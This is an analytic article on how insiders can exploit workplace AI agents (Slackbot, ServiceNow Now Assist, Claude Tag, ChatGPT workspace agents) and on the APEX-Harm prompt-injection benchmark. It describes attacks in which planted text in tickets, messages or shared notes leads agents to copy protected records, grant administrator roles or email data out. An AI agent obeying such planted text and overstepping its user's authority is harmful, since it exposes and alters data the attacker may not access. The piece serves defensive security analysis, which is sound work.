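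Companies can now keep some material away from the AI. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* explains how administrators on the Enterprise+ plan can stop the AI from reading chosen channels and documents. ITPro's *Slackbot just got a big update with MCP and desktop access* reports a similar feature, Confidential Channels, which employees can read but Slack's assistant cannot. If a finance team discussed salaries in such a channel, a contractor would have no authority gap to exploit there, but the team could not ask the assistant about those discussions either.

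That assistant is now called Slackbot, and it reads from many more places than Slack AI did. According to Slack's user guide, it can open all public content in the workspace and any private content the user can open. It can also search the web and use connected apps. In September 2026, Slack announced that administrators could connect Gmail for a whole company at once, making email available to Slackbot and to AI answers. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email, so an attacker no longer needs a Slack account to plant text where Slackbot may read it.

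Slackbot still acts with the asking user's authority, including when it uses outside tools. Slack argues that these connections are not "a new security surface", because each call runs under the user's own permissions. The exception is a login method with a workspace-wide token that identifies no particular user, and Slack advises against using it for sensitive data. Slack's argument is mostly right about permissions but less convincing about planted text, because every connected source is another place instructions can come from.

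The other half of the 2024 rule, that only the asker sees the output, no longer holds everywhere. Employees can tag Slackbot into a channel, where everyone sees its answer. According to Slack's product page, Slackbot draws on public channels there. If private material stays out, a low-privilege insider learns nothing he could not have looked up. Automated workflows need more care because they can post an AI summary of a channel into another conversation, and in August 2026 Slack extended this summary step to private channels. The workflow's builder chooses who sees the summary.

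Slackbot can also do things that Slack AI could not, such as edit shared documents and send email. By default it asks the user to confirm before it changes a shared document, and Slack promises on the product page that "nothing runs without your say". But Slack's settings guide lists an option that lets members skip approvals for file updates. A company that turns it on removes the step where an employee could notice that an edit was not what she had asked for.

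Investigators should have more evidence than they did in 2024. Slack says it now logs the acting user, the action and "the relevant context" for every AI action. If that context includes the messages the search retrieved, investigators could find the attacker's post even when the answer does not cite it.

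## ServiceNow Now Assist: a low-privilege record read by a high-privilege user's agent

Companies use ServiceNow's cloud software to run their help desks and other internal services. An employee whose laptop breaks files a ticket, a record describing the problem in the employee's own words, for support staff to handle. Many employees can write tickets, but far fewer can read other people's, because companies keep personal details, health records and internal notes on such platforms. According to AppOmni (2025), which sells security tools for cloud software, 8,400 organisations use ServiceNow, including 85% of the Fortune 500.

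Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of AI features, which newer documentation calls ServiceNow Otto. It includes agents that each do a narrow job and pass work to one another. In ServiceNow's password reset example, separate agents interpret the request, verify the person's identity, run security checks and complete the reset.

In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, showed that a user who could only file tickets could use this cooperation between agents to read a ticket they didn't have permission to view.

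### How one agent finds another

AppOmni's account describes three settings that let agents call on each other even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. The language model behind them must support agent discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents must belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically puts agents in one team when a company publishes them to the same chat assistant. Each agent must also be "discoverable", which newly published agents are by default.

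If an agent cannot finish a task alone, a component called the orchestrator searches the team for a discoverable agent that can. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, do not realise the orchestrator exists. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* says a discoverable agent runs when it matches something a user has said, but in Costello's test, text in a ticket brought in a second agent.

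### The test

Costello published several ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises tickets to categorise them. Another can read, create and update tickets and similar records. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket with instructions for an agent in the description field.

When the administrator set the first agent to work on this ticket, it followed the instructions and recruited the second. The two agents opened a protected ticket and copied its contents into the low-privilege user's ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

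Costello calls this second-order prompt injection. It is indirect prompt injection with an extra step. The planted text reaches an agent that could do little harm alone, and that agent passes the work to agents with more powerful tools.

Both agents acted with the administrator's permissions. By default, a Now Assist agent has the roles of whoever starts it, regardless of who wrote the text it reads. ServiceNow's access rules correctly stopped the low-privilege user from opening the protected ticket and let the administrator open it.

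Limiting the channel to administrators did not help either, because the attacker never used it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* warns that such limits control who can start an agent but do not affect what it does afterwards. In this set-up the limit helped the attacker, because it meant that only administrators could start the agents.

The attacker received the data through their own ticket. Unlike in the Slack AI case, nobody had to click a link. The data stayed on the company's platform, so a filter on outside links would not have caught the leak.

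The attacker identified the protected ticket by its number, so he had to know the number, but he could not tell from it whether the ticket was worth reading. He did not have to know which agents the company had or what they were called, because the orchestrator looks for a suitable one. He also needed a privileged colleague to run an agent on his ticket, which is fairly likely at a help desk, where staff are supposed to process whatever employees file. Costello published a demonstration but no attack success rate, so it is unknown how often the agents would comply.

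### Changing records as well as reading them

In other tests, Costello got agents to assign roles to the malicious user, including the administrator role. Where the company had set up outgoing email, he could also get them to email the contents of records to an outside address. He concludes that the possible damage depends on the combined tools of the agents on a team. According to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent*, a record operation tool can create, look up, update or delete records.

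The role assignment is more serious than the copied ticket because a user who becomes an administrator no longer needs an agent or a way to send the data back to himself. He can open and change the records directly until someone notices and removes the role. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports an interview in which ServiceNow's technology chief, Pat Casey, said that testers had persuaded an HR agent to alter employees' salaries during an internal security test in 2025.

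Measures that keep information from leaving, such as blocking outside email, don't stop an attacker who only wants to change a record. The damage may also be hard to spot, since a changed field in a personnel record looks like any other field.

### What ServiceNow changed

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation. It also emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents and credited him with the finding, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. In early 2026 the feature was still on by default.

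ServiceNow responded differently to BodySnatcher, another flaw that AppOmni found, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder using only that person's email address. The company patched it in October 2025 and, as CyberScoop reports, had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix. ServiceNow presumably did not class the ticket attack as a bug because every check worked as designed, whereas BodySnatcher let attackers get past a login check.

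The product did change within weeks of the publication. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, announced that role masking had become a required setting in the December 2025 release. He did not mention AppOmni, so the timing may be a coincidence. Role masking gives an agent only those roles that the invoking user holds and that an administrator has also approved for that agent. If U is the set of the user's roles and A is the approved list, the agent runs with

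U ∩ A

ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains that a company can apply further masks to a workflow or a tool, and that each mask can only shrink the set of roles.

Masking would have limited some of what Costello did. An agent that categorises tickets doesn't need a role that lets it appoint administrators, so a sensible approved list would leave that role out. The copied ticket would be harder to prevent this way, because an agent that reads and updates tickets needs a role that opens them, and the mask would have to allow that role.

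According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an agentic workflow*, administrators with the right access can override the requirement for a particular agent. Masking also does not apply to an agent that runs under its own account, which may have more access than the agent's user.

A later release made AI agents on newly activated ServiceNow systems unavailable until an administrator specifies who may start them. Existing customers who upgrade have to opt in. This helps against people who should not be using an agent, but Costello's attacker did not use one.

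### Misconfiguration or design

AppOmni mostly describes the problem as misconfiguration. Costello writes that settings customers can control made the attack possible, and that secure configuration can matter more than protections written into an agent's prompt. A customer could have prevented the attack by changing those settings, without waiting for ServiceNow.

The best evidence for this view concerns supervision. Costello says these attacks succeed only when agents' tools run autonomously, without a person approving each action. ServiceNow's developer documentation suggests that this is not the default, although press coverage of "default configurations" could be read to mean that it is. *AiAgent* lists "copilot", rather than "autopilot", as the default mode for an agent's tool, and the *Building AI Agents Guide* gives the same default for workflows. A separate property that forces whole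 workflows to run autonomously is off by default. A company that let a tool edit records without supervision would therefore have removed a safeguard itself.

But ServiceNow, not its customers, chose the discovery settings. It grouped the agents, made them discoverable and supplied models that supported discovery, often "without users realizing it", in Costello's words. He said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers had to change the defaults to be safe, so this was not misconfiguration in the usual sense of a customer changing a safe setting.

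Even ServiceNow's guidance on supervision is mixed. The sample agent in *AiAgent* has three tools, all set to autopilot, including one that writes to a database, and developers tend to copy samples.

ServiceNow could also have expected agents to sometimes follow planted text. The government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of language models, such as prompt injection. OpenAI advises companies to prevent "untrusted context from independently authorizing consequential actions". Automatic discovery works against that advice, because a ticket's text can influence both what the first agent does and which other agents join the task.

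The stronger argument is that discovery was a design decision whose risks were ServiceNow's responsibility, while responsibility for unsupervised tools depends on how each company set them up. Changing the default would protect more customers than clarifying the manual, because it doesn't depend on them reading about the problem and acting. Costello wants communication between agents to be off by default, which would still let companies turn it on if they have a use for it.

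Calling the problem misconfiguration also suits both companies. ServiceNow can leave the repair to its customers, and AppOmni sells software that checks those customers' settings. AppOmni launched AgentGuard, a monitoring product for ServiceNow agents, on the day Costello published his findings. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how urgent AppOmni makes the risk sound, but ServiceNow did not dispute that the agents behaved as Costello described.

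### What the recommended fixes would have stopped

AppOmni recommends supervised execution for any tool that can change records or send email. With supervision, the administrator in Costello's test would have seen a request to copy one ticket's contents into another, though she had only asked for help with categorising. If she had refused, the text would not have reached the attacker. She could have stopped an email or a new role the same way.

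It works only if she reads what she approves. Someone who handles dozens of mostly routine tickets a day may stop looking closely. Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix was to put a human in the loop, and acknowledged that this would undercut the automation customers are paying for. ServiceNow's customers may not accept that trade-off. In *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026), Paul Fipps, the company's president of global customer operations, says some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. Some agents also start automatically, for example on a schedule, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* notes that these run without a user in the conversation.

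Separating agents into small teams would have stopped the test as Costello ran it, provided that the categorising agent could not edit tickets itself. That agent could still have obeyed the planted text, but no other agent on its team would have had the tools to carry it out. AppOmni acknowledges that separation limits the damage without removing the risk. If the administrator had asked the record-management agent to deal with the ticket containing the planted text, that agent would already have had the tools to read and copy the protected ticket. Such combinations of tools are normal, and *Building AI Agents Guide* recommends a single agent for looking up and updating an incident because both tasks use the same kind of tool.

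Monitoring compares what an agent did with what its user asked for. If an agent asked to categorise something edits someone's roles, that should stand out, and a company that notices quickly can remove the role before the new holder does much with it. But if the agent copies a ticket, the attacker may have read it by the time anyone looks at the alert. AppOmni says AgentGuard can also prevent prompt-injection attacks and quarantine malicious users, but its announcement gives no detection rate.

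ServiceNow has its own monitor, a kill switch for runaway agents. By default it only issues a warning, and it triggers only when an agent has fired repeatedly on at least 25 records, so one copied ticket would not set it off. ServiceNow's logs would be more useful to an investigator because they list the tools an agent ran and remain available for 13 months, long enough to trace a suspicious change to the task in which an agent made it.

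## Claude Tag and ChatGPT workspace agents: shared agents with their own accounts

In the Slack AI and ServiceNow demonstrations, the agent used a colleague's permissions, so the attacker had to wait for that colleague to make a request. Two products from 2026 let an insider make requests directly. Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic still labels a public beta, puts its Claude model into Slack channels, where members give it work by mentioning it. With OpenAI's version, ChatGPT workspace agents, a team builds an agent for a repeated task, and colleagues use it in ChatGPT or Slack.

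In a Slack channel, both products usually use connections that someone other than the person asking has set up. A member can therefore get data from a system where he has no account. The team agent in the salary example works this way.

### Why the agent has accounts of its own

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for not letting the agent borrow a user's permissions. First, agents increasingly work on schedules or respond to events, long after the person who made the request has logged off. Second, several people may direct the same task. When three engineers and a product manager debug something together in a channel, it isn't obvious whose permissions should apply.

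An administrator gives Claude an account in each system it needs. Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app, writes code as the Claude GitHub App, and queries the company's data warehouse (its central database for analysis) through a service account. Administrators group credentials, code repositories, permitted websites and instructions into "bundles", and attach each bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to a single channel. A channel gets the bundles attached to it, to its workspace and to all of Slack. According to Anthropic's documentation, what Claude can do within a channel "never changes based on who asked".

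Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, a member who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access. The company calls this unusual but thinks it is necessary for agents that work independently and for many people at once.

OpenAI's reason for using shared connections is more practical. *Workspace agents security overview* (OpenAI, 2026), current as of April 29, explains that an agent running in ChatGPT can use the connection of the person running it, where the app supports this. In Slack, the agent generally relies on shared connections or ones its builder configured, because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who asks. The same agent might therefore refuse a contractor a file in ChatGPT but open it for him in Slack.

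That reason is convincing for scheduled runs, when nobody is there to log in, and for people who have never linked their accounts. It is less convincing as a claim about Slack in general. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) points out that Slack's own GitHub integration uses the personal GitHub access of whoever types the command. Slackbot also acts with the asking user's permissions. An agent in a channel can respect individual permissions, but then members have to connect their own accounts, and the agent can't help a member who lacks access.

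### One request, from the channel to the database and back

Suppose the contractor is a full member of the workspace and asks Claude in a channel to chart last week's signups. Anthropic describes the route such a request takes:

1. His message starts a working session in a thread under it.
2. Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that Anthropic builds for the thread. The sandbox holds none of the company's stored credentials.
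3. To get the figures, Claude sends a request towards the data warehouse. It has to cross Agent Proxy, a checkpoint between the sandbox and other systems, which compares the destination with the administrator's rules and blocks anything they don't allow.
4. Agent Proxy takes the matching credential from a separate store and attaches it to the request. Neither the model nor the sandbox receives the key.
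5. The warehouse sees a valid request from Claude's service account and answers it. Claude posts the chart in the thread, where everyone in the channel can read it.

The proxy checks where the request is going and which credential belongs with it, but nothing checks whether the contractor may see signup figures. The warehouse can't check this because the request arrives under the service account's name.

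Keeping the credential away from the model is still worthwhile, because a planted message can't make Claude reveal a credential it has never received, and the contractor can't take it and use it elsewhere. But he can still use the access it grants as long as Claude will use the credential for him.

The account behind the credential may also have more access than the term "service account" suggests. According to Tenable, a bundle's connection to a service such as Google Drive reuses the login of the administrator or owner who set it up. Unless the company creates a separate account with fewer rights, the agent may be searching an administrator's Drive to answer the contractor's questions.

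### Whether a channel invitation grants access

Dern (2026) wrote in *Claude Tag* that "a Slack invite is now an access grant." The post was for Oasis Security, which sells software for managing the accounts that programs use. Dern imagines a private channel for the launch of a billing feature, where an administrator has given Claude access to the analytics warehouse and two code repositories. The company then adds a marketer who has never had access to any of them. She asks Claude how many enterprise accounts signed up last week, and it tells her. She could also have it read the source code of the checkout service, including any keys that programmers left there. Nobody approves her access, because no request goes through the company's usual process for granting it. After the launch, the channel goes quiet, but Claude's access and the membership list stay the same.

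Tenable, which also sells security products and has a partnership with Anthropic, says nearly the opposite: "Channel invitations do not confer new permissions on the invitee." Taken literally, that is true. The marketer gets no account in the warehouse, and the administrator decided beforehand what Claude could open. But Tenable also tells companies to manage channel membership as an access boundary and to require approval for invitations to sensitive channels, which suggests that an invitation does grant something. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* confirms this for public channels, warning that a bundle attached to one "grants its access to anyone who joins that channel". Dern's example is hypothetical and her employer profits from the worry, but her sentence better describes what a new member can do.

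Anthropic says administrators can limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member should have and, on Enterprise plans, can also decide who may invoke Claude. The first measure would close the authority gap, because no member could use the agent to open anything they couldn't open themselves. In Dern's example, the company would have to either cut off the channel's access to the warehouse or remove the marketer from the channel.

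It is also the measure companies are least likely to keep up. The same Anthropic post says that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant it "generous access from the start", because its value comes from combining systems. When Pluto Security, another security vendor, examined the product in July 2026, the set-up dialog recommended the whole workspace over a single channel. The right limit also changes whenever somebody joins. A company that has correctly scoped a channel for six engineers has to scope it again when a marketer joins, which takes longer than adding her to the channel.

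The controls on who may invoke Claude also have gaps. According to Anthropic's current instructions, anyone in a channel with Claude in it can address it by default. Companies on the cheaper Team plan can only narrow this to people in their Claude organisation. Companies on the Enterprise plan can restrict it by role, but every built-in role includes permission to use Claude, so the restriction excludes nobody until an administrator creates a custom role without that permission. The restriction also covers only messages that people send themselves, so Claude can still reply when a post from an app or automated workflow mentions it.

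If the company excludes the contractor, Claude ignores his requests but can still read what he writes. His replies in a colleague's thread reach Claude as background, marked as coming from someone who can't use Claude. His only remaining way to influence Claude is to plant text for it to read.

Claude does not answer in a channel that includes a Slack guest unless an administrator allows it. Under the "Channel only" setting, guests can use the access that the company has attached directly to that channel, but not the access that the channel inherits from the workspace. A contractor with a guest account therefore gets much less access than one whom the company made a full member for convenience.

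Anthropic has said it plans an optional check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the asking user's own permissions allow it. ServiceNow's role masking uses the same intersection. The check would have stopped the marketer's question, but it would not stop her from reading Claude's answer to an engineer in the same channel. *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) treats that as a separate problem, since everyone in a channel sees each reply. Solving it means limiting output to what all the recipients may read.

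### What Pluto Security tried

Pluto tested Claude Tag in a workspace it controlled, using harmless marker text and its own websites and repositories. Claude Tag ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time.

Pluto Security first tested the obvious confused-deputy attack, in which someone uses Claude to read a private channel that Claude belongs to and they don't. When a non-member asked from another channel for a summary of the private one, Claude replied that it couldn't find it. A member of the private channel who asked from outside it also failed, whether through message history, search or Claude's memory. Claude read the channel only when someone asked inside it, so a contractor can't reach the finance team's private conversations by questioning Claude in the general channel.

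The researchers then planted instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues, repository documents and a configuration file that Claude loads when it opens a repository. Claude refused all the harmful ones. In one test it filed a bug report, as its user had asked, but left out system details that the repository's template requested and described the template as an attempt to extract data. It did follow a cosmetic formatting rule from the configuration file, so text there can influence it. The tool that fetches channel history helps somewhat by labeling the messages as untrusted data before Claude reads them.

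Claude's access to outside websites was more tightly controlled. When Pluto had Claude contact a website that no rule allowed, Agent Proxy blocked the request, and Anthropic's log recorded the denial along with the Slack user, channel and thread. Asking Claude to read a page on an unapproved site failed the same way. Blocking these requests does less to stop an insider, who can read Claude's reply in the thread.

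These results are better than Slack AI's in 2024, but they come from a small set of attempts. Pluto warns that the model's judgement varies from run to run and that companies should not read the results as "cannot be bypassed". It published no attack success rate over repeated trials. Pluto sells a workplace AI security platform, which gives it more reason to exaggerate the tested product's failures than its refusals.

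The refusals also don't apply to Dern's marketer, who plants nothing. She asks an ordinary question in a channel where Claude has permission to answer, and Claude is supposed to help her.

Since Pluto's tests, Claude has begun to read more of what people post. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), published on August 13, explains that a small classifier previously judged each message separately to decide whether Claude should respond. Claude now considers messages from across the channel together with its memory, and may start work without being mentioned. Planted text can therefore reach the model without a colleague asking a related question, which raises the exposure rate. In channels where Claude repeatedly has nothing to add, it stops paying attention until someone mentions it, and any member can switch off automatic replies.

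### Notes that cross from one channel to another

Claude Tag keeps notes between sessions, including facts that members tell it to remember and others it decides to save. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* at the time of Pluto's tests, Claude Tag automatically shared memory from public channels across the whole workspace.

Pluto had one user save a harmless fact in a public channel. A different user, who had never belonged to that channel, asked about the fact in another public channel, and Claude repeated it word for word with a link to the original message. Later, Claude brought up the same fact when answering a general question that didn't mention it, and added that others had recently asked about it. A fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one.

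This leak is fairly mild, because full members can search public channels anyway. It is more worrying that an insider could add a plausible but false fact to the notes, such as a changed account number or the wrong person to approve a payment. That fact could then reach colleagues in other channels as something the company's own assistant remembers. It need not contain any instruction that Claude could refuse.

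Claude's caution about memory was inconsistent. It refused to save a value that the tester called an access code and warned that the team shared its memory. When the tester then said the value wasn't sensitive, Claude saved it. Claude also told a user that a note would be available in "this channel", although people could retrieve it across the workspace.

Anthropic has since narrowed the sharing. Its current documentation describes channel notes, which stay with one channel, and workspace notes, which are shared across channels. Claude can save workspace notes only from public channels, but it reads them in every channel, including private ones.

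These rules work like Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rule, but none of them works like Biba's integrity rule. When a finance manager uses Claude in her private channel, it reads workspace notes that may have come from a contractor in a public channel. An Owner, the highest administrator of the company's Claude account, can inspect and delete the notes, and members can ask Claude to correct them, but someone first has to notice that a note is false.

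OpenAI's agents keep a separate memory for each Slack channel where a team deploys them and for each ChatGPT user, and they don't combine the two. That prevents the kind of crossing between channels that Pluto saw. It would not help if the manager and the contractor used the agent in the same channel, because they would share its memory.

### Scheduled work that anyone can create

Claude Tag can also run scheduled jobs, which Anthropic calls routines, such as a daily summary of open tickets. In Pluto's test, one channel member set up a daily routine with a single sentence, and Claude did not ask for confirmation or a second person's approval. When Pluto hid a request for a routine inside a ticket and asked for a summary, Claude summarised the ticket and told the user to ask directly if they wanted the routine.

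A routine runs with the channel's access, so it can open only what its creator could already have asked Claude to open. According to Anthropic, a routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation but stops if someone removes him from the channel. The results go to the channel, so a former employee who has lost his Slack account won't see them. A forgotten routine is therefore more dangerous when it changes something, for instance by updating records every night, than when it only reports. Anyone in the channel can list, edit or stop its routines, which makes a suspicious one easier to find but also lets an insider alter a colleague's.

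Pluto Security's companion guide recommends removing departing staff from every channel where Claude works, and regularly checking routines against the list of current employees. OpenAI's agents can run on schedules too. By default, they need a person's approval before writing to another system, though the agent's builder can change that. The default doesn't require approval for reading.

### Who asked, and which log records it

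If the contractor gets signup figures through Claude, the warehouse's log shows Claude's service account instead of his name, so an investigator has to match the query to a Slack conversation to identify him.

Sometimes it is easy to trace an agent's action to the person who asked for it. For each outside request that a person had directly prompted, the network log that Pluto examined identified the Slack user and linked to the thread. Code changes that Claude proposes on GitHub also link to the thread.

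The same log left out traffic to Git, the system that stores and tracks code, and traffic using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. Pluto had Claude create a GitHub issue and found no entry for that hour or the hours around it. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* disclosed the omission. The connected service keeps its own log, which Pluto advises using, so Pluto overstates the problem when it writes in its summary that such actions "leave no trace". But a company that relied only on Anthropic's export would have missed some of the most consequential things Claude did.

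Anthropic now describes the export as "best effort" and warns that a missing entry doesn't prove Claude made no request. It keeps no per-action log of every task and who asked for it. Enterprise customers can, however, get transcripts of the prompts, Claude's tool calls and the results if they have turned on the API that supplies them. A transcript could show an investigator which message preceded an action, evidence that was missing in the Slack AI case. According to Anthropic, deleting a Slack message that Claude has already read does not remove it from the transcript, so an insider can't easily erase the evidence.

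Routines are harder to trace. Anthropic's documentation says that each routine's details include the name of the member who created it, but Pluto did not find a name in the record it examined in July.

OpenAI's records are more complete, at least as the company describes them. OpenAI says in its overview that Enterprise and Edu customers get a trace of every agent run, along with logs of connector calls and of each time an agent reads, writes or deletes memory. Pluto tested only Claude Tag, so it did not check that description.

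### Personal accounts in a shared channel

In June, Anthropic argued that because Claude used no personal credentials in channels, "a shared channel can never become a side door into someone's private documents". Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* accordingly said that tools connected to users' own Claude accounts worked only in direct messages.

According to a personal website's notes on *Claude Tag*, this changed in September 2026, and members can now also use their own connections for requests they make in a channel. If the finance manager asks Claude in the general channel to check something in her own files, Claude can offer to open them with her permissions and post the result in the thread. Claude then acts as a personal assistant like the one in the salary example, with the same return path.

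The feature has several safeguards. Claude asks the manager before using her connections, with a prompt only she can see, and uses them only for her requests. It treats other people's messages in the thread as information, and Anthropic designed it not to let them redirect her task. She can choose to review every result before it appears. If she doesn't, a check holds back results that look sensitive, and its list of sensitive material includes pay records.

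That check "doesn't consider whether other people in the channel have the same access", so an ordinary-looking document that the contractor isn't allowed to read could still pass. Members can also save their approval for future tasks, and the prompt then stops appearing. On the Enterprise plan an administrator can require review of every result, but no setting turns the feature off for a whole organisation, so the company would have to restrict the underlying connectors. The refusals in Pluto's tests aren't evidence about this feature, because it did not exist when Pluto ran them.

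Direct messages, by contrast, have become less restricted. When Pluto messaged Claude privately in July, Claude wouldn't work until the user connected a personal account. Anthropic now says that a full member without a Claude account can use Claude in a direct message for a limited time, and that the session runs under Claude's own identity. The session has the same access as a new channel created by that member. The member can therefore use any access an administrator has granted to the whole workspace, in a conversation that colleagues can't see. Administrators can turn direct messages off, and guests can't use Claude this way.

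### The four questions for each product

| | Claude Tag | ChatGPT workspace agent in Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Where could the attacker write? | A channel Claude is in, a colleague's thread, the shared notes, or connected documents and code | The agent's Slack channel, or files and apps it reads |
| Whose authority does the agent use? | Claude's service accounts, sometimes an administrator's login, or a member's own account for that member's approved requests | A shared connection or the builder's |
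| What is the return path? | The reply in the thread, or a message Claude posts in another public channel | The agent's reply in Slack |
| How much must he know? | Very little for a direct request | That the agent exists and roughly what it is for |

An insider can find out which systems Claude Tag can open by asking it. Access depends on the channel, so members can't work it out from their own permissions, and Anthropic tells them to ask Claude what it can reach. The contractor gets the same answer as an honest employee, who needs it to use the product.

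An insider who plants text for someone else's session needs to know more, and his route for getting information back is less certain. Claude can post in another public channel it belongs to, but it adds a line identifying where the message came from and, if the request was made in a thread, who last addressed Claude there. In Pluto's tests, Claude also asked the person it was working for to confirm before it posted anything that planted text had called for.

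## APEX-Harm: planted content in a shared project workspace

PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI and Pluto Security's tests of Claude Tag each involved too few attempts to estimate how often an agent would do what an attacker wanted. Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) made enough attempts in *APEX-Harm* to estimate this. They gave 12 AI models finance, law and consulting work in simulated company workspaces containing planted text or programs. They recorded whether each agent came across the planted material and whether it then did what the attacker wanted.

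An attacker who could only write text succeeded in 83 of 360 runs, or 23%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never complied, while GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, complied in two thirds of its runs. Some success rates in the same study were above 80%, but those attackers could do much more than write text.

### The work and the workspace

The tasks come from APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor created to test whether agents can complete long professional assignments. It has 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces built by industry professionals, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*.

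Yang and colleagues chose 15 of these tasks, five each from investment banking, law and management consulting. They included nine on which three capable models got full marks, so that a poor result under attack would be less likely to reflect a lack of ability. Each workspace held between 115 and 328 files, along with email, a calendar and chat. The agent could search all of this and run code. One model averaged 57 turns per task.

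The researchers then made 12 attacked versions of each task, 180 in all, and ran every model once on each. They added invented secrets, such as a project passphrase, a client's credit score and an email containing a one-time passcode, to the workspaces and to the users' requests.

The attacker had one of 24 goals, such as getting a client's details into a shared folder or having a file emailed to him. Yang and colleagues chose goals that he could not achieve with his own access. The agent had to supply either information he lacked or the user's permission to act in an application. This is the authority gap from the salary example.

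Some of the goals involve information that does not exist when the task begins. For example, an agent that values a company for an investment bank produces a figure that no permission list covers yet. The attacker may want that figure more than any file already in the workspace.

### What each kind of attack assumes

Static prompt injection is the category that fits a low-privilege insider. The attacker can write in shared files, chat, email or calendar entries, but cannot run programs. He also knows three or four key terms from the user's request, such as the client's name and the type of analysis. An insider such as a contractor could learn these from ordinary conversation at work.

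The attack would probably still work if the insider knew less about the project. In a smaller test of four models, which combined planted text with planted scripts, removing the key terms lowered the average exposure rate from 95% to 86% and the attack success rate from about 53% to 48%. Keeping project names secret would therefore offer little protection.

The other five categories give the attacker more access, or depend on the user's help.

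| Category | What the attacker needs | Average attack success | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static prompt injection | Permission to write text | 23% | 89% |
| Static script injection | Permission to add a script as well as text | 29% | 88% |
| Dynamic prompt injection | A background program that alters shared files while the agent works | 17% | 62% |
| Dynamic script injection | The same program and a script; in half the cases, a user who has told the agent to follow instructions in files | 20–25% | 49–58% |
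| Task-specific script replacement | Control of a script that the user tells the agent to run for this task | 81–84% | not measured |
| Attacker-provided generic script | A general-purpose script that the user tells the agent to run | 73% | not measured |

Some insiders could add a script to a shared folder, though one who can only post messages could not. Running a background program is harder. A contractor whose only access is a Slack login, for example, has nowhere to run one that watches the company's files.

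The high rates in the last two rows come from a different situation, in which the user asks the agent to run a particular script without knowing that the attacker controls it. This is the same Trojan horse attack that early time-sharing computers faced, except that an agent runs the program for the user. An employee who maintains his team's scripts might have this opportunity, but he would have it because colleagues trust his code. The agent is also obeying its own user, so these rates don't show how often it would obey a note from a colleague.

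GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 carried out none of the attacks in the first four categories, but when the user had asked for the script, the attack success rate was between 80% and 100% for Astra and between 50% and 80% for Sonnet. The study's overall average of 41% combines these situations, as does its ranking of the models, in which Claude Opus 5 comes first with an average of 8%. The static prompt injection results are more relevant to a company worried about what its contractors write.

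### Why exposure needs its own number

An attack can fail because the agent never opens the planted text, or because it reads the text but declines to follow it. Many earlier benchmarks placed the text where the agent was expected to look, but in a workspace with hundreds of files the agent may never reach it. Yang and colleagues therefore report the percentage of all runs in which the agent read the planted instruction (the exposure rate) and the percentage of all runs in which the attack succeeded.

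In APEX-Harm, an agent counts as exposed if one of its tools returned text containing both the action the attacker wanted and its target, such as a particular file or recipient. Seeing only a file's name is not enough, and exposure does not depend on whether the agent then obeyed.

In static prompt injection, the agents read the planted instruction in 321 of 360 runs and carried it out in 83. Dividing the attack success rate by the exposure rate gives the success rate once an agent has read the text:

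23% ÷ 89% ≈ 26%

The two figures are close because the agents nearly always found the planted text. In this set-up, a crowded workspace would not have reliably hidden a malicious note from a company's agent.

Elsewhere the difference is large. Under dynamic prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Luna had an attack success rate of 13%, slightly below the 17% average. But it read the planted instruction in only four of its 30 runs, and the attack succeeded in four, so it seems to have obeyed every time it read the instruction. A better search tool could make such an agent much less safe without any change to the model. Products do change in this way. Claude Tag, for example, began reading more of each channel in August.

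Yang and colleagues treat a low exposure rate as a sign of robustness, but Luna's result is a good reason to doubt that. Luna earned less than half the average task score in that category, so it may have missed the attacker's text because it did less of the work.

Other recent benchmarks also track exposure. *MetaPI* (2026) gives one success rate for all attacks and another that excludes attacks confirmed never to have reached the place where the agent would read them. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested agents on workspace tasks and separated safe runs with confirmed contact from those without it. They don't count a run as a successful defence merely because nothing bad happened.

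APEX-Harm measured exposure and success mostly with fixed rules. A program searched the tools' output for the planted instruction and checked the workspace afterwards for signs of the harmful action. These rules settled 70% of the decisions about exposure and 94% of the decisions about success. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was also one of the 12 models under test, decided the rest. One person checked 60 of its decisions and agreed with 38 of 40 on exposure and all 20 on success.

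### What thirty runs can show

Three models illustrate the range of results for static prompt injection. The task score is the average share of the assignment's requirements that the agent met, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Attack success | Exposure | Success once read | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% (2 of 30) | 97% | 7% | 0.841 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0 of 30) | 80% | 0% | 0.821 |
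| GLM 5.3 Flash | 67% (20 of 30) | 97% | 69% | 0.853 |

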